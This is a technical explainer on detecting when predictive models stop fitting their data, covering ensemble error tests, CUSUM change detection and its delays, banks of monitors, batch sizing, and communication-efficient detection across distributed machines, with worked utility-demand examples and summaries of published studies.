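The absolute test usually works sooner. It divides each squared residual by its predicted variance, and for a correct member the result averages 1. With normal noise, the result follows a chi-squared distribution, so it exceeds 10.8 only once in a thousand days. At 30 °C, there is a 97% chance that all three members exceed this limit on the same day. At 25 °C, the chance is 20%, because the floor's bias is smaller. Averaging over several days helps, because the floor's result averages 10 at that temperature, well above the one-in-a-thousand limit of 4.1 for a five-day average.

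In tracking, this statistic is called the normalised innovation squared, where "innovation" means a filter's prediction error. Forsling, Julier and Hendeby (2024), in *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications*, show that a single number can fail to reveal a mismatch when there are several quantities to predict. In their example, an estimator correctly assumes that two errors have variances of 8 and 2, but it also assumes they are independent when their correlation is 0.25. The normalised squared error still averages 2, as it would for a correct estimator. They propose keeping the errors' full covariance matrix, rescaled so that a correct model gives the identity matrix, and testing its largest and smallest eigenvalues. In the example these are 1.25 and 0.75, when both should be 1.

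The test also depends on the assumed noise. Kjellqvist observes that engineers often use simplified models and treat the mismatch as an added disturbance. If the utility's engineers had assumed a standard deviation of 15 units, the V-shape's squared error at 30 °C would be only 3 times the expected value, and a correct member would have an error at least that large on 8% of days. The evidence for the V-shape over the floor would fall from 88:1 to 1.6:1. Assuming too much noise thus hides both signs. Engineers can reduce this risk by estimating the noise from a period when the model worked well and keeping that estimate fixed.

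### Choosing a response

A member that fails a test is wrong as it stands, but new parameter values might still repair it. Suppose the utility lets the V-shape's slope above 16 °C vary and refits it to the two hot days. The slope falls from 4 to about 2, and the predictions become 54 at 25 °C and 64 at 30 °C, which differ from the observations by well under the noise. The largest remaining error up to 35 °C is 8 units, at 20 °C. The V-shape is still the wrong form, but the utility may decide it is good enough.

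An equal blend of the floor and the original V-shape gives exactly the same predictions as the refitted model. But the weights will not converge to that blend, because Bayes' rule assumes that one member is right. To get the best combination, the operator has to find the weights by fitting the blended prediction directly to the data.

The evidence supports different responses in different situations:

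| Response | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Reweight the members | The leading member passes the absolute test in current conditions |
| Refit a member | New parameter values restore good predictions on data not used in the refit |
| Switch to another member | A validated member predicts clearly better on the same recent data and passes the test |
| Add a member | Every member fails, and the inputs are unlike any member's training data |
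| Replace the ensemble | Every member fails on familiar inputs, and refitting does not help |
| Enter a safe mode | No available model passes, and a wrong prediction could do damage before a new one is ready |

Ladnik would allow an automatic switch only between models that engineers have already validated, and only if the new model meets the stability and safety requirements. The scheme does not cover inventing a new model form during operation, which is much harder. It has an intermediate "suspect" state, in which the controller collects more data before it refits anything. The thresholds for entering and leaving this state differ, so a few noisy measurements do not make the controller switch back and forth.

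Refitting at the wrong time can hide the fault that the monitor is supposed to find. Jet engines wear slowly, and Pourbabaee and colleagues identify this normal ageing as a major cause of false alarms. They re-estimate the engine's condition only after a number of flights, often enough to track wear but too rarely to follow a sudden sensor fault. If a fault occurs, they advise stopping the re-estimation.

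### Adding a member when control charts fail

Boca de Giuli, La Bella and Scattolini (2025), in *Learning, fast and slow*, turned some of these choices into an automatic procedure. A control chart plots a statistic over time against a limit that it should rarely cross. Their method uses one chart for the ensemble's errors and one for the inputs of each member. Each statistic is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the average of some reference data, allowing for the spread and correlation of those data. The limits are set so that 99.73% of normal points fall below them. For each new batch, the procedure is:

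1. If the errors are within their limit, keep the ensemble.
2. If the errors are too large and the inputs resemble no member's training data, train a new member on the new conditions.
3. If the errors are too large but the inputs are familiar, conclude that the process itself has changed, discard the ensemble and start again.

They tested the method on a simulated district heating system with five customers. The first member was a neural network trained on a week of data in which each customer's demand for heat was between 100 and 300 kW. On another day in this range, it scored 71.2% on a fit index where 100% is perfect. When the range moved to 150–350 kW, as it might in winter, the score fell to 26.3%. Both charts exceeded their limits, so the procedure trained a second network on a week of the new data.

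The next test had one day in each range.

| Model | Fit over the two days |
|---|---|
| First network alone | 48.6% |
| Second network alone | 42.0% |
| One network trained on both weeks | 42.1% |
| Simple average of the two networks | 54.1% |
| Ensemble weighted by the inputs | 69.5% |
| The same ensemble with fast correction | 92.9% |

The single network was trained on the same data as the ensemble but did much worse, which is good evidence that specialised members help in this system. But the study covers only one simulated plant and one kind of network, so it does not show that a larger or better-trained single network would also fail.

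Each member's weight in this ensemble is inversely proportional to the distance between the current inputs and that member's training data. Because the weights don't depend on past outcomes, they can be used for planning ahead, when the inputs are known but the outcomes are not. This weighting would also suit the utility, whose best member depends on temperature. But the weights cannot respond to a pure concept shift, which has to be detected with the error chart.

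The fast correction is a separate model that learns the ensemble's latest errors from at most four hours of data and adds its estimate of the next error to the forecast. The method charts the ensemble's errors before this correction, because the correction could easily hide a structural mismatch, as refitting does in a single model.

The error limit is somewhat suspect because it comes from the ensemble's own past errors. The chart therefore shows whether the errors are worse than usual for that ensemble, and one that was poor from the start could pass. The limit was 187.5 for the first network and 1,027 for the two-member ensemble. If the errors were normally distributed, it would be about 38 for the system's 17 outputs. The heating system's physics never changed in these tests, so they provide no evidence about the rule for discarding an ensemble.

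### AdaLED

A system with a slow but trusted model can fall back on it instead of stopping. AdaLED, from Kičić, Vlachas and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive learning of effective dynamics*, uses an ensemble of neural networks to speed up expensive physical simulations. The simulator provides the outcomes, but running it at every step would defeat the purpose, so AdaLED works in cycles:

1. The simulator and the networks run together briefly, and the networks receive the simulator's true states.
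2. They then run independently from the same state, and AdaLED measures how far apart they end up.
3. If the error and the ensemble's uncertainty are both below their thresholds, the simulator pauses and the networks continue alone. Otherwise the simulator continues.
4. When the networks run alone, control returns to the simulator as soon as the uncertainty crosses its threshold, or after a maximum number of steps.

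The networks train on the simulator's new results throughout. The squared uncertainty is the average of the variances that the networks predict for their own errors plus the variance between their predictions. AdaLED uses outcomes to determine whether to use the ensemble, and stops using it based on disagreement between the networks.

One test used the Van der Pol oscillator, a simple system whose motion depends on a parameter μ. The ensemble had five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They had trained only on μ = 3 when μ changed abruptly to 1 at step 50,000. Their predictions diverged, and after seven steps the uncertainty crossed the threshold and the simulator took over. The networks soon learned the new regime. When μ returned to 3, they continued without interruption, because AdaLED had kept enough old data for them to stay accurate in that regime. The maximum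 share of steps they could handle with these settings was 75.6%, and they eventually came close to it.

The quick alarm depended on the networks receiving μ as an input in this test. The change in μ therefore gave them an unfamiliar input, and their random differences made their predictions diverge. If μ had been hidden, they would probably have kept predicting the old motion in close agreement. AdaLED would then have detected the error only at its next comparison with the simulator, after as many as 120 steps without a check.

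### Learned dynamics models in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many agents also learn a world model, often called a dynamics model, which can predict rewards as well as states. Each prediction can be checked against the outcome one step later, so these models are well suited to competition. *Multiple Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2002) used a fixed library of such models, and a 2006 method called RL-CD added new ones as the system met new conditions. *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection* (2024) points out that these early methods assume a set of separate, deterministic regimes. Robots also wear gradually, and a library of separate models does not naturally represent slow drift.

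Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to neural networks and continuous motion. Their method, MBCD, keeps a dynamics model and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each regime it has met. After each step, it compares how probable the observed state and reward were under different models and adds the evidence to a CUSUM, a running sum that resets to zero whenever it would become negative. When the evidence is strong enough, the agent switches to an old model and its policy if they fit, or starts a new pair if no old model fits. Alegre and colleagues compare this to a person who learns to walk with crutches after an accident and later goes back to a normal gait.

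MBCD needs no training before deployment and no list of possible regimes. In the MBCD paper's experiments, it outperformed methods that train in advance to adapt quickly, particularly when the new regime was unlike anything in that training. In theory, it has the shortest possible worst-case detection delay for a given false-alarm rate, in the limit of very rare false alarms. But the classical result behind this guarantee assumes that the distributions before and after the change are both known, and the agent does not yet have a trained model of a new regime.

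Competition also requires data on which the models differ. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) argues that passive detection of a hidden change can fail because the data contain no information about it, a problem no statistical test can fix. For example, a robot that only turns right collects no data on whether its left turns have changed. The remedy is to intervene, for example by trying a left turn when it is safe. A utility cannot intervene on the weather, so it has to wait until summer for data on summer conditions.

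In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) studied how an agent should respond to a changepoint alarm. The agent used one large world model to control a simulated walking robot, and a CUSUM test monitored the model's prediction loss. The test compared each loss with roughly the previous 100 values, because the loss also drifts while the agent is learning. In three runs, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, with no false alarms before the change.

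Yang then compared three responses: continuing to train on all the stored data, restarting the dynamics model from scratch as a stand-in for MBCD, and keeping the model while discarding all but the latest 10,000 of about 150,000 stored transitions. Each response began exactly at the change to make the comparison fair. The table shows the average reward per episode.

| Change and period | Keep all data | Restart the model | Forget old data |
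|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled, first 30,000 frames | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled, next 60,000 frames | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved, first 30,000 frames | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved, next 60,000 frames | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Keeping all the data was clearly the worst choice in the long run, because the model kept learning the old dynamics from the old transitions. Forgetting gave the fastest recovery, but its later advantage over restarting was within the variation between runs. When gravity rose by only half, however, the agent that kept all its data recovered to a reward of about 900, roughly its level before the change, while the one that forgot levelled off at about 716. Much of the old experience was still valid, so discarding it did more harm than good.

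Each run had only one change, so the experiment could not measure the main benefit of a library, which is reusing an old model. If gravity returned to normal, an agent that had discarded its old data would have to relearn how to walk, while MBCD could reuse its saved model and policy.

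## How fast an alarm can come at a given false-alarm rate

CUSUM, the running sum of evidence that both Yang and Alegre et al. used, is also the benchmark for other monitors. When the distributions before and after a change are known, no method has a shorter worst-case delay at the same false-alarm rate.

### CUSUM and its delay

Let f₀ be the distribution of the observations in normal conditions and f₁ their distribution after the change. CUSUM measures the evidence in an observation x by the log-likelihood ratio, ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)], which is positive when x is more probable after the change. It adds this to a sum W that never falls below zero:

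new W = max(0, W + ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)]).

The alarm comes when W reaches a threshold b. The reset at zero stops a long normal period from delaying the alarm, as a minimum weight does in multiple-model estimation.

Suppose the observations have a standard deviation of 1 and their mean moves from 0 to 1. The log-likelihood ratio for an observation x is then x − 0.5. W would be 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.4 after the observations 0.2, −0.7, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6, respectively.

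Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in *Quickest Change Detection* that a CUSUM threshold of b = ln γ is enough to keep the mean time between false alarms at or above γ observations. For each time at which a change could have started, the ratios f₁/f₀ of all observations since then are multiplied together. While nothing has changed, each ratio averages 1, so the sum of these products grows by 1 per observation on average and takes at least γ observations on average to reach γ. CUSUM raises an alarm when the largest product reaches γ, and because that product can't exceed the sum, the alarm can't come sooner.

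After the change, each observation adds on average D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀. The delay is therefore about

ln(γ) / D.

In the example, D is half the squared shift, or 0.5. With γ = 10,000, the threshold is 9.21, so the delay is about 18 observations.

The formula's relative error approaches zero only as false alarms become very rare. A more accurate standard approximation gives a delay of 19 observations at this threshold and a mean time between false alarms of about 64,000 observations, far more than the operator asked for. Lowering the threshold to 7.35 would reduce that time to 10,000 and the delay to 15.

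Making false alarms 100 times rarer adds only nine observations to the delay in this example. Small shifts take much longer to detect than large ones, because D is proportional to the square of the shift. When the utility's customers switch to heat pumps, cold-weather demand rises by 15 units against daily noise of 5, so D is 4.5 and an alarm takes two or three cold days, even with γ = 10,000 days. A rise of 2 units would take about 115 days to detect.

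A long mean time between false alarms does not make a false alarm unlikely within that time. With a mean of 10,000 observations, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 10,000 is about 63%. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) shows that a constant threshold cannot keep this probability low over a long run, and proposes thresholds that grow with the logarithm of time.

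### Expecting the wrong change

CUSUM needs an f₁, and the operator rarely knows what the next change will be. Wu and Yang (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models*, worked out the cost of a wrong guess. The evidence per observation becomes

D(truth, normal) − D(truth, guess),

where the first term is the divergence of the true new distribution from the normal one, and the second is its divergence from the distribution that the monitor expects.

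If the monitor is designed to detect a move to +1 and the mean moves to −1, the two terms are 0.5 and 2, so the sum drifts down by 1.5 per observation and stays near zero. The table shows this monitor's average time to an alarm after various changes, calculated with the closer approximation and a threshold of 9.21.

| True mean after the change | Evidence per observation | Average time to an alarm, in observations |
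|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.5 | 7 |
| 1 | +0.5 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 108 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 1,400 |
| 0 (no change) | −0.5 | 64,000 |
| −1 | −1.5 | several trillion |

The move to −1 makes an alarm much less likely than it was before anything changed.

A wrong guess at f₁ can still be useful, however, if it is closer to the truth than the deployed model is. On a 25 °C day, the utility's deployed line is off from true demand by 51 units and the floor by 15. The floor is the wrong form, but a CUSUM that uses it as f₁ rises by 47.5 on that one day, about five times the threshold. After the switch to heat pumps, by contrast, all three members still make the same predictions on cold days, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1 and the sum never changes.

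A wrong guess does not increase false alarms, because the ratio still averages 1 in normal conditions. A constant threshold makes a false alarm certain eventually, so Wu and Yang cannot be right that, with a threshold of ln A, the probability of a false alarm before the change is at most 1/A however late the change comes. Their proof treats the average of the largest product as equal to the largest of the products' averages.

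Wrong assumptions about normal conditions can also make a monitor perform worse. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) studied streams of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a classifier was right. In one case the true rate rose from 0.3 to 0.6, but the CUSUM assumed a rise from 0.4 to 0.7. With those assumptions, each observation after the change adds on average only 30% of the evidence it would add with the correct rates. Across all the rates in the study, a CUSUM with errors of this size did substantially worse than a method that assumed no rates in advance.

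### The price of a bank of monitors

An operator who cannot predict the change can run several CUSUMs, each with a different guess, and raise an alarm when any reaches the threshold. In an ensemble, each alternative member can supply one guess. With eight monitors, the products of likelihood ratios grow by 8 per observation in total instead of 1, so the threshold must rise by ln 8, or 2.08, to keep the same guarantee. If one of the eight guesses is right, the delay in the Gaussian example is (9.21 + 2.08)/0.5, or about 23 observations instead of 18.

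The difference is the extra delay from using a diverse bank of monitors, and it grows slowly with the size of the bank. A bank of a hundred monitors would have a delay of about 28 observations. For eight monitors, the extra delay equals ln 8/D, so it is longer when the change is less conspicuous. It is half a day for the heat pumps but 26 days for the two-unit rise in demand.

Whether the bank is worth its added delay on expected changes depends mostly on how long an unexpected change would otherwise go undetected. If the single monitor would take 365 observations to detect an unexpected change and the bank would take 23, the bank has the shorter average delay when more than about one change in 80 is unexpected. The bank is a poor choice if the operator knows what will go wrong, as with a sensor that always fails in the same way, or if none of the extra guesses is closer to the truth than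 the deployed model.

The ln 8 rule is also a worst case. When the sums rise and fall together, as they often do, simulation can find a lower threshold with the same false-alarm rate. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) used simulation to set several methods for monitoring many data streams to the same mean time between false alarms, 1,000 observations. Methods that pooled evidence across streams benefited most when 25 streams changed together.

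A single monitor can sometimes replace a bank. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (2026) designs a CUSUM for the least favourable change in a known class, and proves that its delay for any change in the class is, to first order, at most ln(γ)/D, where D is the value for the least favourable change. If the mean could rise to any value of at least 0.5, the operator would design for 0.5. A rise to 0.5 would take 74 observations to detect and a rise to 1 would take 25, about as long as with the bank of eight. This works because all the changes go in the same direction, and a monitor designed for a rise would miss a fall.

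Another option is to estimate the change from the data. For each possible starting time, the generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test uses the new distribution that best fits the data since then. A mixture test instead averages the likelihood ratios over many possible changes. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, as false alarms become very rare, both tests have the same first-order delay as a CUSUM set up with the true new distribution. But neither can generally be computed by updating a single running sum, so both require storing past data, in practice only a limited window of it.

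Someone still has to choose the window, and *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) compared two ways to avoid relying on a single choice. The first ran seven CUSUMs in parallel, with windows doubling from 2 to 128 observations, and stopped at the first alarm. The second mixed the predictions from the seven windows and fed the result into one CUSUM. In simulations with 5 and 100 variables, the best version of the mixture had a shorter delay than the parallel CUSUMs at every false-alarm rate.

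Uncertainty about normal conditions slows all of these methods. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls it "extremely oversimplified" to assume a single known distribution before and after the change. If the operator knows only a range of possible normal distributions, D has to be measured from the distribution in that range that most resembles the new data. When the normal mean could be anything up to 0.2, detecting a shift to a mean of 1 takes at least 29 observations, to first order.

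If the monitor has to learn the normal mean as it runs, a change can come too early to detect. A GLR test that compares m observations from before a change of size 1 with n from after it gains expected evidence of about mn/(2(m + n)). To reach the alarm threshold of 9.21, it needs about 29 new observations if it has 50 old ones, and about 230 if it has 20. With 18 old ones, the expected evidence never exceeds 9, so an alarm would depend on chance noise. For this reason, *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires changes to be both large enough and far enough apart. Its method restarts a learning agent whenever a GLR or similar test detects a change in the rewards. The method works without advance knowledge of the changes' timing or size, but its guarantee covers only changes that leave enough data on both sides.

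### Combined shift detectors

A bank can also contain different kinds of test. In *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021) combined tests on a model's inputs with tests on its predictions, and tried them on 21 tabular datasets with ten types of artificial shift, none of them a pure concept shift.

The usual way to combine k tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by k. Adding ln k to a CUSUM threshold has the same purpose. The correction is too strict when the tests overlap. For example, a two-class model's probabilities add up to 1, so a KS test on the first class and one on the second are the same test, yet the correction lowers the significance level from 0.05 to 0.025.

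Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt therefore set the level from data. For each dataset, they compared random splits of the original, unshifted data 100 times and took the 5% quantile of the resulting p-values as the level. For the prediction test on two-class tasks, this level averaged 0.089. Duplicate tests alone would explain a level of 0.05. The excess may come from tied probabilities and from a few very unbalanced datasets, where the p-values cluster near 1. Because a quantile from only 100 runs is imprecise, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

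The table shows the share of correct verdicts by batch size. The combined detector uses the KS tests on both inputs and predictions, with levels set from data.

| Cases per batch | Predictions only | Inputs only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

These scores can mislead because each dataset had ten shifted cases and only one unshifted case. A detector that always raised an alarm would score 0.91, higher than anything in the table. The comparison also favours the combined detector, because the two single tests used standard thresholds while the combined detector's were set from data. Setting thresholds from data made the input test more sensitive on all ten types of shift, so part of the combined detector's lead comes from its thresholds.

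The detection rates for individual shifts are better evidence that the tests complement each other. With 1,000 cases, when the researchers removed part of the largest class, the prediction test detected 23% of shifts, the input test 11% and the combination 34%. When they kept only the majority cases closest to the smallest class, the rates were 44%, 100% and 100%. Under one kind of adversarial noise, the rates were 72%, 77% and 98%.

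### Batch size

Many of the tests in earlier sections work on batches, so they can't raise an alarm until a batch is complete. Small batches fill quickly but contain little evidence. The table shows the average delay for a test on the batch mean when the true mean moves from 0 to 1 at the start of a batch. Each threshold gives one false alarm per 10,000 observations on average.

| Observations per batch | Chance of an alarm per batch | Average delay, in observations |
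|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 305 |
| 5 | 15% | 34 |
| 10 | 53% | 19 |
| 20 | 94% | 21 |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 50 |

With a batch size of one, the test is the original control chart, which Shewhart introduced for factory quality control. It judges each measurement alone, so it is slow to detect small changes. Page proposed CUSUM to use earlier measurements as well. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate has a delay of about 15 observations here.

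The best batch size also depends on the size of the change. It is 10 or a little more in this case, but if the mean moves only to 0.5, batches of 10 take about 150 observations on average to detect the change, and batches of 40 take fewer than 60. An operator who chooses the batch size for a large shift will therefore be slow to detect a small one.

### Dependent data, gradual change and late outcomes

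The delay formula assumes that observations are independent, but forecast errors often persist from one day to the next, so several bad days in a row may have a single cause. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring observations is 0.5 and falls geometrically with distance. A shift of 1 then provides only a third as much information per observation, and the best possible delay rises from 18 to about 55. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version of CUSUM that achieves this delay by comparing each observation with what the previous ones predict. The ordinary CUSUM would still raise alarms quickly after a change, but its false alarms would be more than a hundred times as frequent as with independent data.

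Gradual changes take longer to detect, as they did for the neural networks in the streaming study by Sá Neves and colleagues, because the early part of the change provides almost no evidence. If the mean rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 100 observations, a CUSUM designed for a jump to 1 counts the first half of the rise, on average, as evidence against a change. The alarm comes roughly 80 or 90 observations after the rise starts.

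Waiting for late outcomes adds to all these delays. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) uses the model's own probabilities in place of the missing outcomes. A loan with a predicted default risk of 20% counts as 0.2 of a default until the real outcome arrives. The error this introduces depends on how well calibrated the model still is. In tests on real data, the method recovered recall (the share of positive cases the model finds) in some settings, but it only partly corrected other measures, such as precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are right).

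### Temporary swings and lasting switches

Monitors often discard or discount old data to react to new conditions. Prati and de Faria describe the two usual ways. A sliding window keeps only the latest observations. Exponential fading multiplies the weight of every old observation by a factor α at each step, which gives a memory of about 1/(1 − α) observations, or 100 when α is 0.99.

A short memory makes a monitor fast, but it can also make a temporary swing look like a lasting switch. Peng (2026), in *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits*, proves that no choice of threshold removes this problem. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between options A and B. For half of each period A's average reward is 0.4 higher than B's, and for the other half it is 0.2 lower. A is better by 0.1 on average, so the agent should stay with A. The proof compares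 this world with one where B becomes permanently better by 0.2:

1. Let the permanent switch begin at the moment when an ordinary bad half-period for A would begin.
2. For the next half-period, the observations in the two worlds have exactly the same distribution.
3. A monitor that adopts B within that time in the second world, with some probability, therefore does so with the same probability in the first, where it is a mistake.

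If the monitor's memory is shorter than half a period, it cannot use earlier swings to recognize the current one, and it risks raising the same false alarm every period. A monitor that reliably avoids these false alarms has to wait at least half a period before it reacts to a lasting change that at first looks like a swing. For a utility whose errors swing with the seasons, that wait is half a year, so if a lasting change begins in autumn and looks just like an ordinary winter, nobody can identify it before spring.

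The result is consistent with the optimality of CUSUM, which assumes that conditions are steady both before and after the change. Peng also notes that a CUSUM with a full memory could avoid the false switches, but with the same half-period delay.

In simulations with 24 agents, Peng varied the thresholds of two established change detectors. Settings that detected nearly all real switches had false-switch rates of 60% to 90% when the rewards fluctuated without a real switch. One detector still had a false-switch rate of 27% at a threshold so high that it missed half the real switches.

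An operator who does not know the length of the swings can run several windows, each twice as long as the one before. Peng's version uses the shortest window whose results have consistently agreed with those of the longest. Using J windows adds ln J to a logarithmic term in the margin of error, much as running several monitors raises the alarm threshold. The longest window must cover at least a full period, and the method needs an initial calibration of up to twice that window's length.

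## What members must send each other, and what silence costs

The monitors described so far can read every member's output immediately and without overhead. That is not true when the members run on separate machines, such as phones, hospital servers or battery-powered sensors. These systems usually have a fusion centre, a machine that combines messages from the others and decides when to raise an alarm. Engineers have to choose what each member sends and what the fusion centre should conclude when nothing arrives.

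### Types of message

Suppose each member is an image classifier with ten million 32-bit weights, and each image has 224 × 224 pixels of three bytes each.

| Message | Size | What the fusion centre can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 raw images | 150 MB | Test the inputs, and run its own copies of the members on them |
| All of a member's weights | 40 MB | Compute that member's answer to any input it already has |
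| Answers to 1,000 shared images, one byte each | 1 KB | Compute the disagreement rate |
| A running evidence score | 4 bytes | Run a combined CUSUM |
| A vote for or against a change | 1 bit | Run a slower combined CUSUM |
| An alarm | 1 bit, sent only when a member raises one | Pass the alarm on |

A radio link of 10 kilobits per second would take about nine hours to send the weights and less than a second to send the 1,000 answers.

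The sizes in the table leave out the addresses and other headers in an ordinary internet packet, which take up at least 28 bytes. A one-bit vote therefore takes at least 29 bytes, and a four-byte score at least 32. Below a few dozen bytes, shrinking a message saves almost nothing, and sending fewer messages saves more. Evidence scores can be added together, so a machine that makes 1,000 observations a second can send one total per second, which adds about a second to the delay.

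To measure how often members disagree, they must answer the same inputs. If two hospitals each run a member on their own patients, the answers may differ only because the patients do. One hospital would have to send its images to the other, which is expensive and may be illegal. They could instead agree on a fixed set of test images, but comparing answers on those can only reveal changes in the members, for example after retraining. To detect a change in the world, the members need to answer the same new inputs. Sharing inputs is easy for the utility, whose input is a single temperature.

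Evidence scores don't have this restriction. Each member compares its own observations with its own expectations, so the fusion centre can add scores from members that saw entirely different inputs. But each score measures the evidence for only one guess about the change, so testing eight guesses takes eight scores.

### Ten machines and one change

Suppose the utility serves ten districts, each with its own machine, and demand in every district rises by about 1.6 units on the same day. The daily noise has a standard deviation of 5 units and is independent between districts. Each machine then gains 0.05 units of evidence a day on average. With a mean of at least γ = 10,000 days between false alarms, the delay formula ln(γ)/D gives these results:

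| What the machines send | Evidence per day | Average delay, in days |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one machine monitors alone) | 0.05 | 184 |
| One bit each per day | 0.32 | 29 |
| A full score each per day | 0.50 | 18 |

In the one-bit version, each machine sends a 1 if demand is more than 0.8 units above the forecast. This happens on 44% of normal days and 56% of days after the change, so each bit is weak evidence. On average, it still provides 63% as much evidence as the full 32-bit score.

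If the machines send only alarms, each runs its own CUSUM, and the fusion centre acts on the first alarm. The threshold has to rise from 9.2 to 11.5 because any of the ten machines can raise a false alarm. By a rough calculation, the first alarm comes after about 100 days. That is faster than one machine alone, because noise usually pushes at least one of the ten over the threshold early, but far slower than sending one bit a day. Each machine may have too little evidence to raise an alarm for months, even when the combined evidence of all ten would have been overwhelming.

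This utility should send the full scores, which take only 40 bytes a day before headers. One-bit votes make sense mainly for small radio sensors whose protocol has very short headers.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Every district changes at once.** If only one does, it adds 0.05 a day to the total while the other nine subtract 0.45, so the alarm practically never comes.
- **The noise is independent.** Districts with the same weather make similar errors, so ten of them provide less than ten times the evidence. Ten members that predict the same district's demand share all of its noise.
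- **The machines know the size and direction of the change.** A wrong guess can make the evidence negative, as it can for a single CUSUM.
- **Every message arrives on time.** A fusion centre that waits for the slowest machine adds that machine's lag to the delay.

### Censoring

Banerjee and Veeravalli (2014), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Outlying Sequence Detection in Sensor Networks*, drop the assumption that every machine changes. Each machine runs its own CUSUM and sends its score only while the score is above a limit (censoring). The fusion centre counts a missing score as zero and raises an alarm when either the largest score or the sum of the scores passes a threshold, depending on the rule chosen. As false alarms become very rare, the largest-score rule achieves the shortest possible delay if exactly one machine is affected, and the sum rule achieves it whichever machines are affected.

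With a limit of 3, a machine in the ten-district example would send a score on only about 4% of normal days. If the fusion centre uses the largest score, withholding the lower scores loses no alarms, because any score high enough for an alarm is also high enough to send.

If the fusion centre uses the sum, silence delays the alarm. A machine that starts from zero takes about 48 days on average to reach 3, and until then the centre doesn't receive the small scores that could have added up to an early alarm. The optimality result does not contradict this, because it applies in the limit of a very high alarm threshold, where such a delay no longer matters. The delay is also short when the change is large. After a switch to heat pumps, each machine gains 4.5 units of evidence per cold day, so most would pass 3 on the first cold day.

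Censoring also makes silence ambiguous, because a fusion centre that counts silence as zero cannot distinguish a machine with nothing to report from one with a flat battery or one whose messages are lost. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short message sent at fixed times to confirm that the machine is running. An hourly heartbeat of one packet uses about 700 bytes a day, which can easily exceed the data used to send the scores.

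### Skipping observations

A machine can save even more if it sometimes doesn't measure at all. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, propose a version of CUSUM, called DE-CuSum, that does this:

1. While the score is zero or higher, take every observation and add its evidence, as in an ordinary CUSUM.
2. If the score falls below zero, leave it there and skip observations. Add a small amount μ to the score for each one skipped.
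3. When the score is back at zero, start observing again.
4. Raise an alarm when the score passes the threshold.

In the earlier example, where the mean may move from 0 to 1, an observation of −0.7 lowers a score of zero to −1.2. If μ is 0.1, the machine then skips the next 12 observations. An observation of 0.4 would lower the score by only 0.1, so the machine would skip one. The stronger the evidence that conditions are normal, the more observations the machine can safely skip. With these settings, it uses at most 17% of the observations before a change.

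The score is never higher than that of an ordinary CUSUM on the same data, so the same threshold does not give more false alarms. The average delay is longer by at most a constant that does not depend on the threshold. The proof requires a lower limit −h on the score, which also prevents one extreme observation from switching the machine off for months. With h = 2 and μ = 0.1, a pause can last up to 21 observations. This is longer than a delay of 18, so an operator who expects large changes should choose shorter pauses.

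Skipping observations at random is much worse. A machine that ignores half of them this way collects evidence half as fast, so its delay roughly doubles, from 18 to about 37. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2011) describes an earlier version of the method, which assumes that the operator knows how likely a change is at each step. That version can use up to 70% fewer observations before the change, while its average delay stays within 10% of the delay of the best method that uses every observation.

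Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, replace the pauses with a measurement that uses fewer resources. In their example, a battery-powered vehicle has a motion sensor and a video camera, which is more informative but uses more power. The vehicle starts with the camera and switches to the motion sensor when the score falls below zero. It switches back when the motion sensor's readings return the score to zero, or after a set number of observations. The average detection delay is within a constant of the delay with the camera always on.

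An ensemble could work the same way, with one small member running all the time and the rest running only when its evidence of a change rises. But the proof assumes that the always-on measurement can detect every change that the other one can, only more slowly. A structural mismatch can easily break this assumption. If the small member and the deployed model are both straight lines refitted every few days, both can fit each new season well, and the small member would never trigger the others.

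### Drift detection in federated learning

Federated learning trains a model across many devices without pooling their data. Each device, called a client, trains a copy on its own data and sends the weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result. With ten million weights and ten clients, one round transfers 800 MB, so there is a strong incentive to retrain only when the data have changed. (This literature usually says "drift" for a shift over time.)

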